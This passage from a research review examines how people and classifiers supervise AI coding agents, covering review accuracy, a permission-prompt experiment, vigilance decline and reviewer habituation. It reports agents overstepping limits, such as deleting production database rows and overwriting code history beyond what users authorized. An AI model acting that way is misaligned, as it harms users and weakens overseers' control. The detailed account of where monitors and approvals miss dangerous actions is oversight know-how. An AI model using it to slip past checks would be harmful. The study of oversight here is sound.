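Agents also did worse on changes that mixed several kinds of files, such as source code, tests and configuration. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private company codebases, where only 23% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Codebase size made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the size of the change.

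Most of the bugs that agents missed were in files they had opened. The six strongest models opened the right file in 96% of reviews and commented on the file in 80%, but identified the bug in only 56%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in about 8% of their steps. In one case, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described its intended behavior. The author's explanation led these later reviewers to repeat the author's mistake. In another case, Opus 5 used the faulty line as the standard for judging the rest of the file.

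According to Yang and colleagues, people are better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. This pattern may come from how the researchers collected the bugs. Half were bugs that human reviewers had missed, and the researchers included these only if someone had reported faulty behavior. People seldom report code for being hard to maintain, but they are likely to report severe failures. Human reviewers would therefore seem good at catching maintainability problems and poor at catching severe bugs even if they were equally good at both.

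### Reading the finished change, and how large it should be

No experiment described here compared people who watched an agent work with people who read its finished change. In the studies of human programmers, pairs in Thailand did better than inspection teams, and pairs in Karlsruhe did about as well as solo programmers whose code was reviewed, with similar effort. But both members of each pair were building the program, so these results don't favor watching alone. Someone who only watches an agent has no share in the design or typing, which removes much of what could have made pairs better.

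Watching a fast agent live also doesn't leave enough time to read its code. The Karlsruhe reviewers read 118 lines an hour. If an agent writes 200 lines in ten minutes, a supervisor following live would have to read about ten times as fast. If the agent takes three hours to write the same 200 lines, the supervisor could read them afterwards in under two hours. For ordinary bugs, reading a small finished change is probably a better use of the supervisor's time. This doesn't apply to commands that do damage when they run, because later review can't prevent the damage.

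The case for leaving all review until the end is weaker when changes are large. At the Karlsruhe pace, the median change in the benchmark, 189 lines, would take about an hour and a half to read, and a change of 1,000 lines would take more than eight hours. Professionals with a good editor may be considerably faster than students with a printout, but few people will spend a whole day on a pull request. Yang and colleagues cite research that found people review larger changes less effectively and make a smaller share of useful comments.

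A wrong approach also wastes more time in a large change. If the agent has misunderstood the task in a 60-line change, the reviewer can reject it after a few minutes and have the agent start again. In a 2,000-line change, the reviewer may read for hours before finding that the design can't work. Large tasks therefore justify having someone approve the plan first, and perhaps check again when the main structure exists. These checks let a person step in when a live partner would help most, without having to watch the work in between. The person who approved the approach is less suited to judging it afresh at the end, so a large change also needs a reader who was not involved.

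Yang and colleagues recommend splitting unrelated changes into separate pull requests. But splitting a single feature just to make each part shorter could make bugs harder to detect. In their data, a bug had 1.7 times the odds of detection when the change was one standard deviation smaller, and 2.6 times the odds when it was visible in the changed lines. These are correlations from agents' reviews, so they may not predict what would happen if a team split its changes, or how well human reviewers would do. In the lockout feature, for example, if one pull request counts failed logins and another handles successful ones, each reviewer could assume that the other part resets the count.

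## The permission prompt experiment with 1,053 testers

When a developer approves an agent's actions one at a time, the permission prompt is the last chance to stop a damaging command. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on how well people use that chance, in the article announcing that an automatic classifier would take over most of these approvals by default.

### One dangerous command per session

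Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

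The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so their false alarm rate is unknown. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's own employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. To do better, the testers would have had to refuse fewer than 1 in 250 harmless prompts.

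The setting may have made the testers look more careless than developers are at work. If a command wipes a database in a test environment, the tester loses nothing. Some testers may have recognized the danger and approved the command because they knew the environment was disposable, and the vendor would have counted that as a miss. It is also unclear how much programming the testers normally do, since the article calls them professional testers and the caption on Anthropic's chart calls them paid developers.

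Other features of the experiment should also have helped the testers. People who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and real commands are often harder to judge than those in the experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these 105 reports, the users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

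Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean either that one tester in seven reads every prompt or that every tester reads one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could look for careful people to supervise its agents, while in the second it would have to change the prompts. Older research on monitoring tasks gives some support to the first interpretation. *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961), a US Army research plan, cites a study in which people took the same visual tests four weeks apart. Their scores had a correlation of 0.82 or more, so the people who missed a lot the first time usually did so again.

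Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

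### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

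The testers caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed (6 of 116) and 15% of those it blocked (137 of 937). If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and both would have missed about 100 commands instead of 110. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, probably because some commands looked less dangerous than others.

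If every command had needed approval from both, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. The overlap explains only a small part of why this gain is so small, so getting people to notice more would raise the catch rate far more here than getting them to notice different things. A tester with the same catch rate but fully independent misses would have raised the total to just 90.5%, while one who independently caught 60% of the commands would have raised it to 95.6%.

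The correlation between the person's misses and the classifier's is 0.09, by the formula in the fourth section. It could not have been higher than 0.14, because one checker misses 86% of the commands and the other misses 11%. The correlations between language models are well above this, at 0.24 to 0.39, but the difference doesn't show that a person is a better second checker than another model.

The overlap also depends on just six catches. If the 1,053 commands were all separate cases, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands the researchers used. If they used only a few, the classifier may have made most of its 116 errors on one or two of them, and the testers' poor results on those would be weak evidence of shared blind spots in general.

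A developer working on their own code might add more than the testers did. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee authorized. It missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, one user had said to "clean up the PR", and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the code's history. The user knows what they meant and could spot the misunderstanding immediately. The testers had little opportunity to use such knowledge, because the dangerous command was unrelated to anything they had asked for.

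Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who already check every action carefully. The experiment suggests that few people do this, at least among paid testers.

### From 17% to 5%

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

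This looks like people becoming less attentive, but the article does not say that the researchers randomly assigned the timing of the dangerous prompt or the length of a session. Careful readers take longer over each prompt, so fewer of them may have reached the fiftieth. Suppose that a fifth of all testers are careful and catch 60% of dangerous commands, while the rest catch 2%, for an overall rate of 13.6%, the same as in the experiment. If careful testers made up 26% of the people who saw the dangerous command early but only 5% of those who saw it late, the catch rates would be 17% and 5%, even if nobody's attention had changed.

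Some of the fall is probably real. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the permissions questions, a third said they had become less careful with requests over time. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher. But the respondents were describing how they had changed as they got used to agents, which is slower than a change within one session.

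The figures also can't show whether the testers became more reluctant to refuse or worse at recognizing danger, because that depends on how often they refused harmless prompts. If they refused 5% of harmless prompts throughout, they were no better than chance at recognizing danger by the end.

Anthropic's method could settle most of this. The researchers changed only the text of the prompt, so they could safely repeat the experiment in developers' own projects, showing each person several dangerous commands at random points. They would also need to count how many harmless prompts each person refused.

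### Why rejection rates don't measure accuracy

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of its plans. As the first section explained, even a perfect supervisor would approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe. The problem is easier to see if we write out what a rejection rate consists of:

rejection rate = b × catch rate + (1 − b) × false alarm rate

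Suppose b, the share of requests that are dangerous, is one in 1,000. A user who refuses every dangerous request and 2.9% of the harmless ones then has the same 3.0% rejection rate as a user who approves every dangerous request and refuses 3.0% of the harmless ones. When danger is this rare, the rejection rate almost entirely measures false alarms, including refusals of harmless actions that the user just didn't want.

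Users also decide which prompts they see. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. For 43% of users, the rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The 3% therefore covers only the prompts that users had not already turned off. An earlier Anthropic article gave an approval rate of 93%, compared with 97% now. Users may have become less careful since then, but the agent may also have improved, or the mix of prompts may have changed.

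Neither the 39% rejection rate for plans nor the 3% rate for prompts measures how often people catch mistakes. People can reject a plan because it contains a mistake, because they have thought of another requirement, or because they prefer a different design. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would catch about 39% of the faulty ones without being able to tell them from good ones. The 39% rate does suggest that users are willing to refuse an agent, so a general reluctance to refuse probably isn't what keeps the rejection rate for prompts so low.

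People report handling prompts more carefully than the experiment suggests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). More than three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. If Anthropic's testers had behaved like this, they should have caught far more than 13.6%. The two groups may differ, since many of the practitioners were describing their own work. Reading a request also doesn't guarantee understanding it. One interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another.

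### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's clock test, described in the first section, is the usual explanation for results like these. Its six-inch pointer moved one step every second. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, it made a double step 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of steps. PsyToolkit, which offers a version of the task online, gives the rate as just over 0.5%.

Some people watched the clock for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break. The people who took the break recovered fully. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter about the attention of tank crews, reports that without a break, performance fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 later studies that used simple visual signals. When the signal did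 not move, performance fell only slightly, and almost all of the drop came in about the first 35 minutes. Teichner attributed the larger drops with moving signals partly to tired eyes.

The telephone call that revived people's attention came an hour into a two-hour watch and encouraged them to try harder. In another two-hour watch, Mackworth instead told people in advance to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft would enter a danger zone. Shalev reports that this had no effect. A reminder at the start of a session to read every prompt would probably also do little, but an interruption partway through might help.

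The vigilance decrement, in which attention fades over half an hour, can explain only a small part of the testers' poor results. They missed 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session and 86% overall. If a break or a telephone call had kept everyone at the early rate, they would have caught about three more of every hundred dangerous commands.

The *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* summary describes a pattern closer to this one, in which detection on more complex monitoring tasks is low almost from the start and changes little afterwards. It also reports that 20% to 50% of the people in one experiment showed no decline. Deciding whether a command is dangerous is more complex than noticing a double step, so a low detection rate from the start is less surprising than the clock test would suggest.

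### Rare targets

People also detect a smaller share of signals when they are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds. The target was a row with one slightly larger disk, and the share of rows that were targets varied from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people found a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. This suggests that rarity makes people less willing to report a target, though not necessarily less able to recognize one.

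The effect can outlast the conditions that caused it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had practiced with frequent signals did better in a later test than those who had practiced with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. The 1961 Army document instead reports that the benefit lasted only if signals stayed frequent. Both report that people used to rare signals keep missing them when they become more common. A supervisor who has approved a thousand harmless commands in the past month may start the next session expecting more harmless commands.

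Two recent experiments asked people whether to approve agents' actions when unsafe ones were common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of e-mail and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and 34 of the participants had to approve or refuse every action.

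| Experiment | Share of requests that were unsafe | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description of the action | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined consequences shown | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |

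People with no software background refused more than four times as large a share of unsafe requests as Anthropic's testers did, so lack of expertise is unlikely to be the main reason for the testers' 13.6% refusal rate. The rarity of dangerous commands could be the main reason, but these experiments also differ from Anthropic's in other ways. Their participants had nothing to do except judge the requests, and the sessions were short, about 11 minutes in Yan's study and 20 minutes in the other.

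The definition of an unsafe action also differs. Yan's study counted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight as unsafe, but 30 of the 34 people allowed it, perhaps because they thought it was helpful. The group refused 68% of the other unrequested actions.

Hossain and colleagues also found that a prompt's content matters. In one of their scenarios, the user wants an auditor to see only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The usual prompt describes the last step, which looks harmless. Another version also showed the user's original instruction, the history of the file and a sentence stating the combined effect. With this version, d′, the measure from the first section, rose from 1.3 to 1.8, so people were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones and weren't just refusing more requests overall.

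Most of the improvement came from the additional facts. A plain log containing the same facts did nearly as well, and the researchers could not rule out that the two were equally good. The median decision took 33 seconds with the longer prompt, which showed the combined effect, and 16 seconds with the usual one. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour.

A classifier could make dangerous requests less rare among those a person sees by passing on only the ones it flags as suspicious. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones, about 18% of the requests that reach the person will be dangerous. The person would never see the dangerous actions that the classifier missed, but might take the others more seriously. Yan tested a filter with another group of 44 people. A model approved eight of the 18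 actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person. This group refused 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than the people who saw all 18. But unrequested actions were common in both groups, so the experiment does not show whether a filter helps when dangerous requests would otherwise be rare.

### A navigator's task or a different one

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical events, as when driving on a long, empty highway. They distinguish it from sustained attention, which requires active and continuous processing, as when driving through a city at rush hour. A navigator who follows every line, asks questions and expects to take over the keyboard is doing something much closer to sustained attention. Bryant's pairs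 talked almost constantly, unlike someone staring at a pointer.

Permission prompts don't fit the definition of vigilance very well either. In Mackworth's test, people had to notice a signal that was over in a second, and those who missed it did nothing. A permission prompt stops the agent until the supervisor responds, so the supervisor can't overlook it. They can still miss a danger by failing to notice that this prompt is different from the last 50, but only if they press "approve".

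A better parallel is the Sustained Attention to Response Task, which Klein and Feltmate describe in their history. People see a stream of digits and press a key for every one except, say, the 3. The mistake is to press for a 3. These errors are associated with a bias towards responding, as expected when pressing is nearly always right. Like permission prompts, the task trains people to make one response and occasionally requires them to withhold it. But the digits appear at a fixed pace, and a 3 is much easier to recognize than a dangerous command.

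In pair programming, the driver doesn't ask the navigator to approve each line, and a navigator who says nothing hasn't authorized anything. Navigators also know what the code is for and have helped decide how to write it. The 13.6% figure is therefore poor evidence of how many errors a navigator catches, or how many a supervisor would catch by discussing a plan or reading a finished change.

It is more relevant to the account lockout example from the first section, in which an agent asked to run a command on the live customer database. The name of the database was in the prompt, just as the danger was in the text that Anthropic's testers saw. That developer had more reason to care and knew which database was which, so they would probably have done better than 13.6%. But if the request had come after 50 harmless ones, approving it would have taken the same click as the others.

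## How reviewers of agent code change over months

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. People who review agents' finished work might also become less careful over a longer period, as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this change in reviews of pull requests that coding agents submitted to open-source GitHub projects in the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers came to approve more and comment less, but the reason is much harder to establish.

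### Early and late reviews by 400 people

The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, with a median of 17 reviews per person. Each review approved the change, requested changes or only commented. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in date order, split them at the midpoint and compared the two halves. They also divided the reviews into ten groups, or deciles, from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest.

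| Measure | Groups compared | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the change | First and last deciles | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | First and last deciles | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | First and last deciles | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

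Yu and colleagues report that change requests fell from 11.2% to 5.6% between the first and second halves, but their decile table shows that these figures are for the first and last deciles. Averaging the deciles in each half gives a smaller fall, from about 8.9% to 6.7%. The 22% fall in comments is also between the first and last deciles.

About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The increase was clearest for GitHub Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin, another agent, it was 3.8 points, which could be due to chance. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests and found only 11 weeks of Copilot activity in it, so many of these reviewers changed within three months.

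The approval rate is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. If a reviewer comments three times on a pull request and then approves it, the rate for that pull request is 25%. If the next pull request needs only two rounds of comments, its rate is 33%, although the reviewer approved both. Part of the increase may therefore come from reviewers needing fewer rounds, because the code was better, the instructions were clearer or they looked less closely.

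The merge rate for agent pull requests changed less. Pinna and colleagues found a steady rise only for Devin, from about 60% to 80%, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no significant change over time in Python projects. These figures include people reviewing an agent for the first time, which could hide a change among experienced reviewers.

### Why the decile figure is larger

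Approval rose 14.5 points between the first and last deciles and 6.7 points between the two halves, but these are mostly the same trend measured over different distances. The first and last deciles are nine steps apart, and the averages of the two halves are five steps apart, so in a steady trend a 6.7-point rise between the halves would correspond to about 12 points between the first and last deciles. The observed rise is a little larger because approval rose most steeply at the end.

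Heavy reviewers could have distorted the decile figures. If Yu and colleagues had sorted reviews by their raw number, placing one person's 80th review after another's 17th, the last decile would have contained only heavy reviewers, who might have been more approving from the start.

This probably did not happen. The approval rate averages 29.3% across the first five deciles and 36.7% across the last five, almost exactly the rates for the two halves of each person's reviews. The figures should match if the researchers placed each review by its position in that person's own history, so that everyone contributes to both early and late deciles.

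Heavy reviewers still count for more in every decile. The 173 people with at least 20 reviews wrote 74% of the total. Giving all 400 people equal weight is safer. Calculated this way, the average approval rate rose from 30.5% in each person's early reviews to 36.6% in their late ones, or 6.1 percentage points.

### Earned trust, workload and habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have seen an agent do good work and reasonably decided to trust it more. They may have had too many pull requests to review properly. Or they may have become habituated and begun to approve by reflex. The explanations predict somewhat different things:

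| Explanation | Approvals | Comments per review | Waiting time | Approval of human-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | Rise | Fall if there is less to correct | Little change | Little change |
| Workload | Rise | Fall | Rises | Rises too |
| Habituation | Rise | Fall even if faults are as common | Little change or a fall | Little change |
| Observed | Rose | Fell | Rose | Fell or stayed level |

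Yu and colleagues favor the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust an agent would still inspect its code as closely as before, and they interpret the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers were inspecting less. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more, with a correlation of −0.56.

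This argument is weak because reviewers mostly comment when they want something changed. Suppose an approving review contains 0.3 comments on average and any other review contains 1.3. If approvals rise from 28% to 42%, the average falls from 1.02 to 0.88, even if reviewers read every line as carefully as before. That drop would account for more than half of the observed fall.

Many comments on agent pull requests are instructions rather than criticism. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, classified people's review comments and found that 28% of those on agent pull requests were commands to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing check. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, commands made up 26% of the comments on agents' work and under 2% of those on people's. Reviewers who learn to give an agent better instructions at the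 start will write fewer such comments later.

The longer waiting time fits the workload explanation best. It runs from when a pull request is opened to when it is reviewed, so it includes time when nobody was looking at the code. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests waited longer in the queue while people spent less time reading them, but they did not measure reading time.

Workload had a similar effect at a software company that set out to double its output using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers until April 2026. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave twice as many approvals without comment. If Yu's reviewers behaved the same way, their average number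 of comments would fall even though they did as much careful reviewing as before. The company also introduced automatic reviewers, which may have made some silent approvals more reasonable.

Someone who stops reviewing and merges the agent's work anyway leaves no approval to count, so this most complete form of rubber-stamping would not appear in Yu's data. Duma and colleagues found that 61% of agent pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review.

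### The same projects' human-written code

Reviewers do not appear to have become more lenient in general, because their approval rate for code written by people fell while their rate for agents' code rose. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects for comparison. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' work and 37.8% for people's. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about 10 points higher. The rate for agents reached 41.7% in July.

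This is evidence against general leniency. It is also evidence against workload as the only explanation, unless busy reviewers saved time mainly on agents' code. It does not distinguish earned trust from habituation, since either could affect only how reviewers treat agents' code.

The monthly rates could come from different people, because only 728 people reviewed both kinds of code and just 26 had enough agent reviews in both periods to be compared with themselves. Developers may also have given agents more of the routine work, leaving people with changes that were harder to approve. The decline in the rate for human-written code is also uncertain, because a later paper by two of the same researchers describes that rate as having no clear direction.

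Agents may also have improved, since all four main agents in the study received updates in 2025. Yu and colleagues argue against this because approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate with only 17 reviews. The median size of agents' changes stayed the same, but size is a poor measure of quality.

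### What happened to the comments

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, returned to the same 400 reviewers in September 2026. They expected that people who were paying less attention would write vaguer and more repetitive comments, perhaps even before they began approving more. They measured four properties of 10,104 inline comments:

- the variety of the vocabulary
- how unpredictable the words were
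- references to particular files, lines or names in the code
- whether the comment asked a question or suggested an action

None of the four declined significantly. Comments also stayed about the same length, at 17.6 words in the first decile and 17.5 in the last. In the earlier study, words per review had fallen from 18.6 to 13.5. The two results agree because reviewers wrote fewer comments, and a fall from 1.01 to 0.79 comments of about 17.5 words each would reduce the total from about 18 words to 14.

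This is evidence against a gradual decline in the effort reviewers put into each comment. It doesn't rule out habituation, because reviewers who approve without reading leave no comments to analyze. It is also consistent with the rise in silent approvals at He's company.

The follow-up did find a change using sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance, but different reviewers changed in different directions. They may have been reviewing different code. A classifier that used these differences to identify late comments had an F1 score of 0.74, which combines how many it found with how often it was right. Calling every comment late would have scored 0.71, so a team could not rely on such a tool to detect careless reviewers.

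### Whether more defects got through

Neither study measured defects, and the approval rate is not a substitute, because it can rise either when the agent improves or when reviewers approve more faulty changes. Suppose 70% of changes are faulty, and reviewers at first approve every sound change and reject every faulty one. If the agent improves until only 63% are faulty, approvals rise from 30% to 37% and reviewers still approve no faulty changes. Approvals also rise to 37% if the agent stays the same and reviewers begin to approve one faulty change in ten, but then about a fifth of the approved changes are faulty.

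*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared what happened to merged code in 177 projects. For each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that went unreviewed, a project's agent-written lines were replaced or removed about 6% faster relative to its human-written lines. That measure includes any later change, not only bug fixes, and the six project characteristics analyzed explained only 6% of the variation. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

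Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired a fault in an earlier one. Such a repair followed 4.5% of merged agent pull requests within 30 days. In projects where both agents and people wrote pull requests, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's. Across all projects, the agent changes that needed repair had received slightly less review than those that didn't. But within a single project, a change with ten times as many review comments and other review entries had 2.4 times the odds of needing repair. This is presumably because difficult changes attract more discussion and also break more often, so it is hard to tell from such records how much the review helped.

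At He's company, silent approvals doubled while the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. That fall is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measure would miss faults that developers repaired in other ways or had not yet noticed. None of these studies followed individual reviewers to see whether they let more defects through as they became more approving. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still called for long-term studies that connect the evidence available at review with later defects.

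### Trust without a partner

Reviewers of agents' code seem to have become less wary over time, as two programmers may when they start working together and learn each other's habits. At first, reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* describes a reviewer who told Devin not to edit a particular file, then had to repeat the instruction because Devin had not fully undone its changes. Much later, the same reviewer approved another of Devin's pull requests with little discussion after it had passed 13 of 15 automated checks. The reviewer may have had good reasons for this confidence or may just have become used to Devin.

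A human partner can explain why they chose an approach, so the other person can judge the reasoning as well as the result. In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 158 of 225 respondents said that AI-written pull requests were harder to approve than human-written ones. One respondent explained that there was no author to ask about the intent behind the code. An agent can also change overnight when its developer updates the model, so a reviewer's experience with the earlier version may no longer apply.

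Well-founded trust should also be selective. A programmer might trust a partner's database queries but still check their security code. Agents' work is uneven too. Pinna and colleagues found that projects merged 83% of bug fixes by OpenAI's Codex but only 46% of Devin's. Yet among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by about the same amount for both, 9.4 points for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. That looks more like habituation than earned trust. However, the result comes from only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and among all repeat reviewers, approval of Codex rose just 1.8 points.

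A team could learn more by recording approvals separately for each kind of task and checking whether they rise mainly where the agent has made few mistakes. The result would help the team decide whether to rotate reviewers, as Yu and colleagues recommend, because replacing a reviewer whose trust is well founded removes someone who knows where the agent tends to fail.

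## How developers supervise agents in practice

Review records show what people approved, but not how they worked with the agent beforehand. Researchers have studied this by watching people use AI tools and, more often, by asking them about their habits.

### Human pairs and Copilot users on the same task

In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 19 computer science students to work in pairs or alone with GitHub Copilot. The six pairs and seven Copilot users had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines of Python. The researchers recorded the pairs' conversations and asked the Copilot users to think aloud.

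The version of Copilot the students used was much simpler than a coding agent. It ran on an early OpenAI model called Codex (not the current coding agent of the same name) and suggested code as they typed. Students had no convenient way to ask it questions.

Welter and colleagues divided the recordings into episodes, each beginning when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge, and classified how each episode ended. Pairs averaged 35 episodes per session and Copilot users averaged 18, almost the same number per person. The share of episodes in which someone accepted a contribution without fully understanding it was more than twice as high with Copilot. But pairs got sidetracked and left about one episode in eight unresolved, which almost never happened with Copilot.

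This suggests that people examine an AI tool's suggestions less critically than a partner's, but the method may exaggerate the difference. Someone working alone has nobody to convince, so they may understand a suggestion and accept it without saying why. One person classified all the episodes, although four others checked a sample. Copilot users also had about half as many episodes per session, so both groups may have accepted a similar number of contributions on trust in each program.

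Students could also learn things from Copilot that they hadn't asked about. Most of those using it forgot the "commit" statement that saves a change to the database. Copilot often suggested one, and the students realized that their other functions needed it too. A human navigator could have prompted them in the same way.

*Will Your Next Pair Programming Partner Be Human?* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) followed 39 undergraduates through a semester-long web development course in late 2024. Each student completed two assignments with human teammates, two with teammates and AI, and two alone with AI. The AI tools were Copilot and a chatbot. Students scored highest when they worked with teammates and AI, and lowest when they worked alone with AI. They mostly asked the AI about syntax and concepts, and turned to teammates to exchange ideas.

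These scores don't show that a human partner helps people supervise AI. A group of two or three can outscore one person just because it is more likely to include a strong programmer. No student worked alone without AI on the six assignments, so the scores also can't show whether AI helped the students who worked alone.

### Seven stages of supervision

Park and colleagues studied how developers supervise agents that carry out whole tasks. They watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised the agents. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's model of human supervisory control, which describes how people oversee systems such as autopilots and industrial robots.

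Sheridan's supervisor makes a plan, "teaches" the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it, and intervenes if necessary. After intervening, the supervisor can give new commands. When the task is finished, the supervisor uses what they learned from it in the next plan.

Park and colleagues found that coding agents required a different set of stages:

| Stage | What the developer does | What comes next | Closest stage in Sheridan's model |
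|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and approach, often over several drafts | Monitor or wait | Plan, and the first round of teaching |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and edits | Review, or a new plan if something is fundamentally wrong | Monitor |
| Wait | Does something else while the agent works | Monitor or review | None |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | Teach, manual fix, update assets or the next plan | Part of monitor |
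| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or wait | Teach, after an intervention |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Review | Intervene |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files or tools for later tasks | The next plan | Learn |

One participant, a backend developer building a prototype of a web game, put the instructions into the plan, so that "the planning itself was the teaching". While the agent worked, the developer alternated between reading its output and doing something else. The developer stopped the agent if something seemed badly wrong, and would return to planning if the problem was fundamental.

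Another participant's account shows the later stages more clearly. This developer was adding a dashboard and delete features to an application, and revised the plan with AI until satisfied before handing it over. The plan still couldn't capture every intention, so the agent guessed at what was missing. The developer found these guesses only in review, when comparing the result with the original intention.

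Developers then corrected the work either through the agent or by hand. One participant usually told the agent what the instructions had left out. Another, who was fixing a trading system, edited the code directly because it was faster. Either way, the developer had to review the work again. Some then updated project rules or documents so that the next task would start with better instructions.

Sheridan separates planning a task from teaching it to the machine because an autopilot needs exact commands. A coding agent can act on a plan in ordinary language. This saves the teaching step, but the supervisor loses a chance to notice missing details, so much of the checking happens after the work is done.

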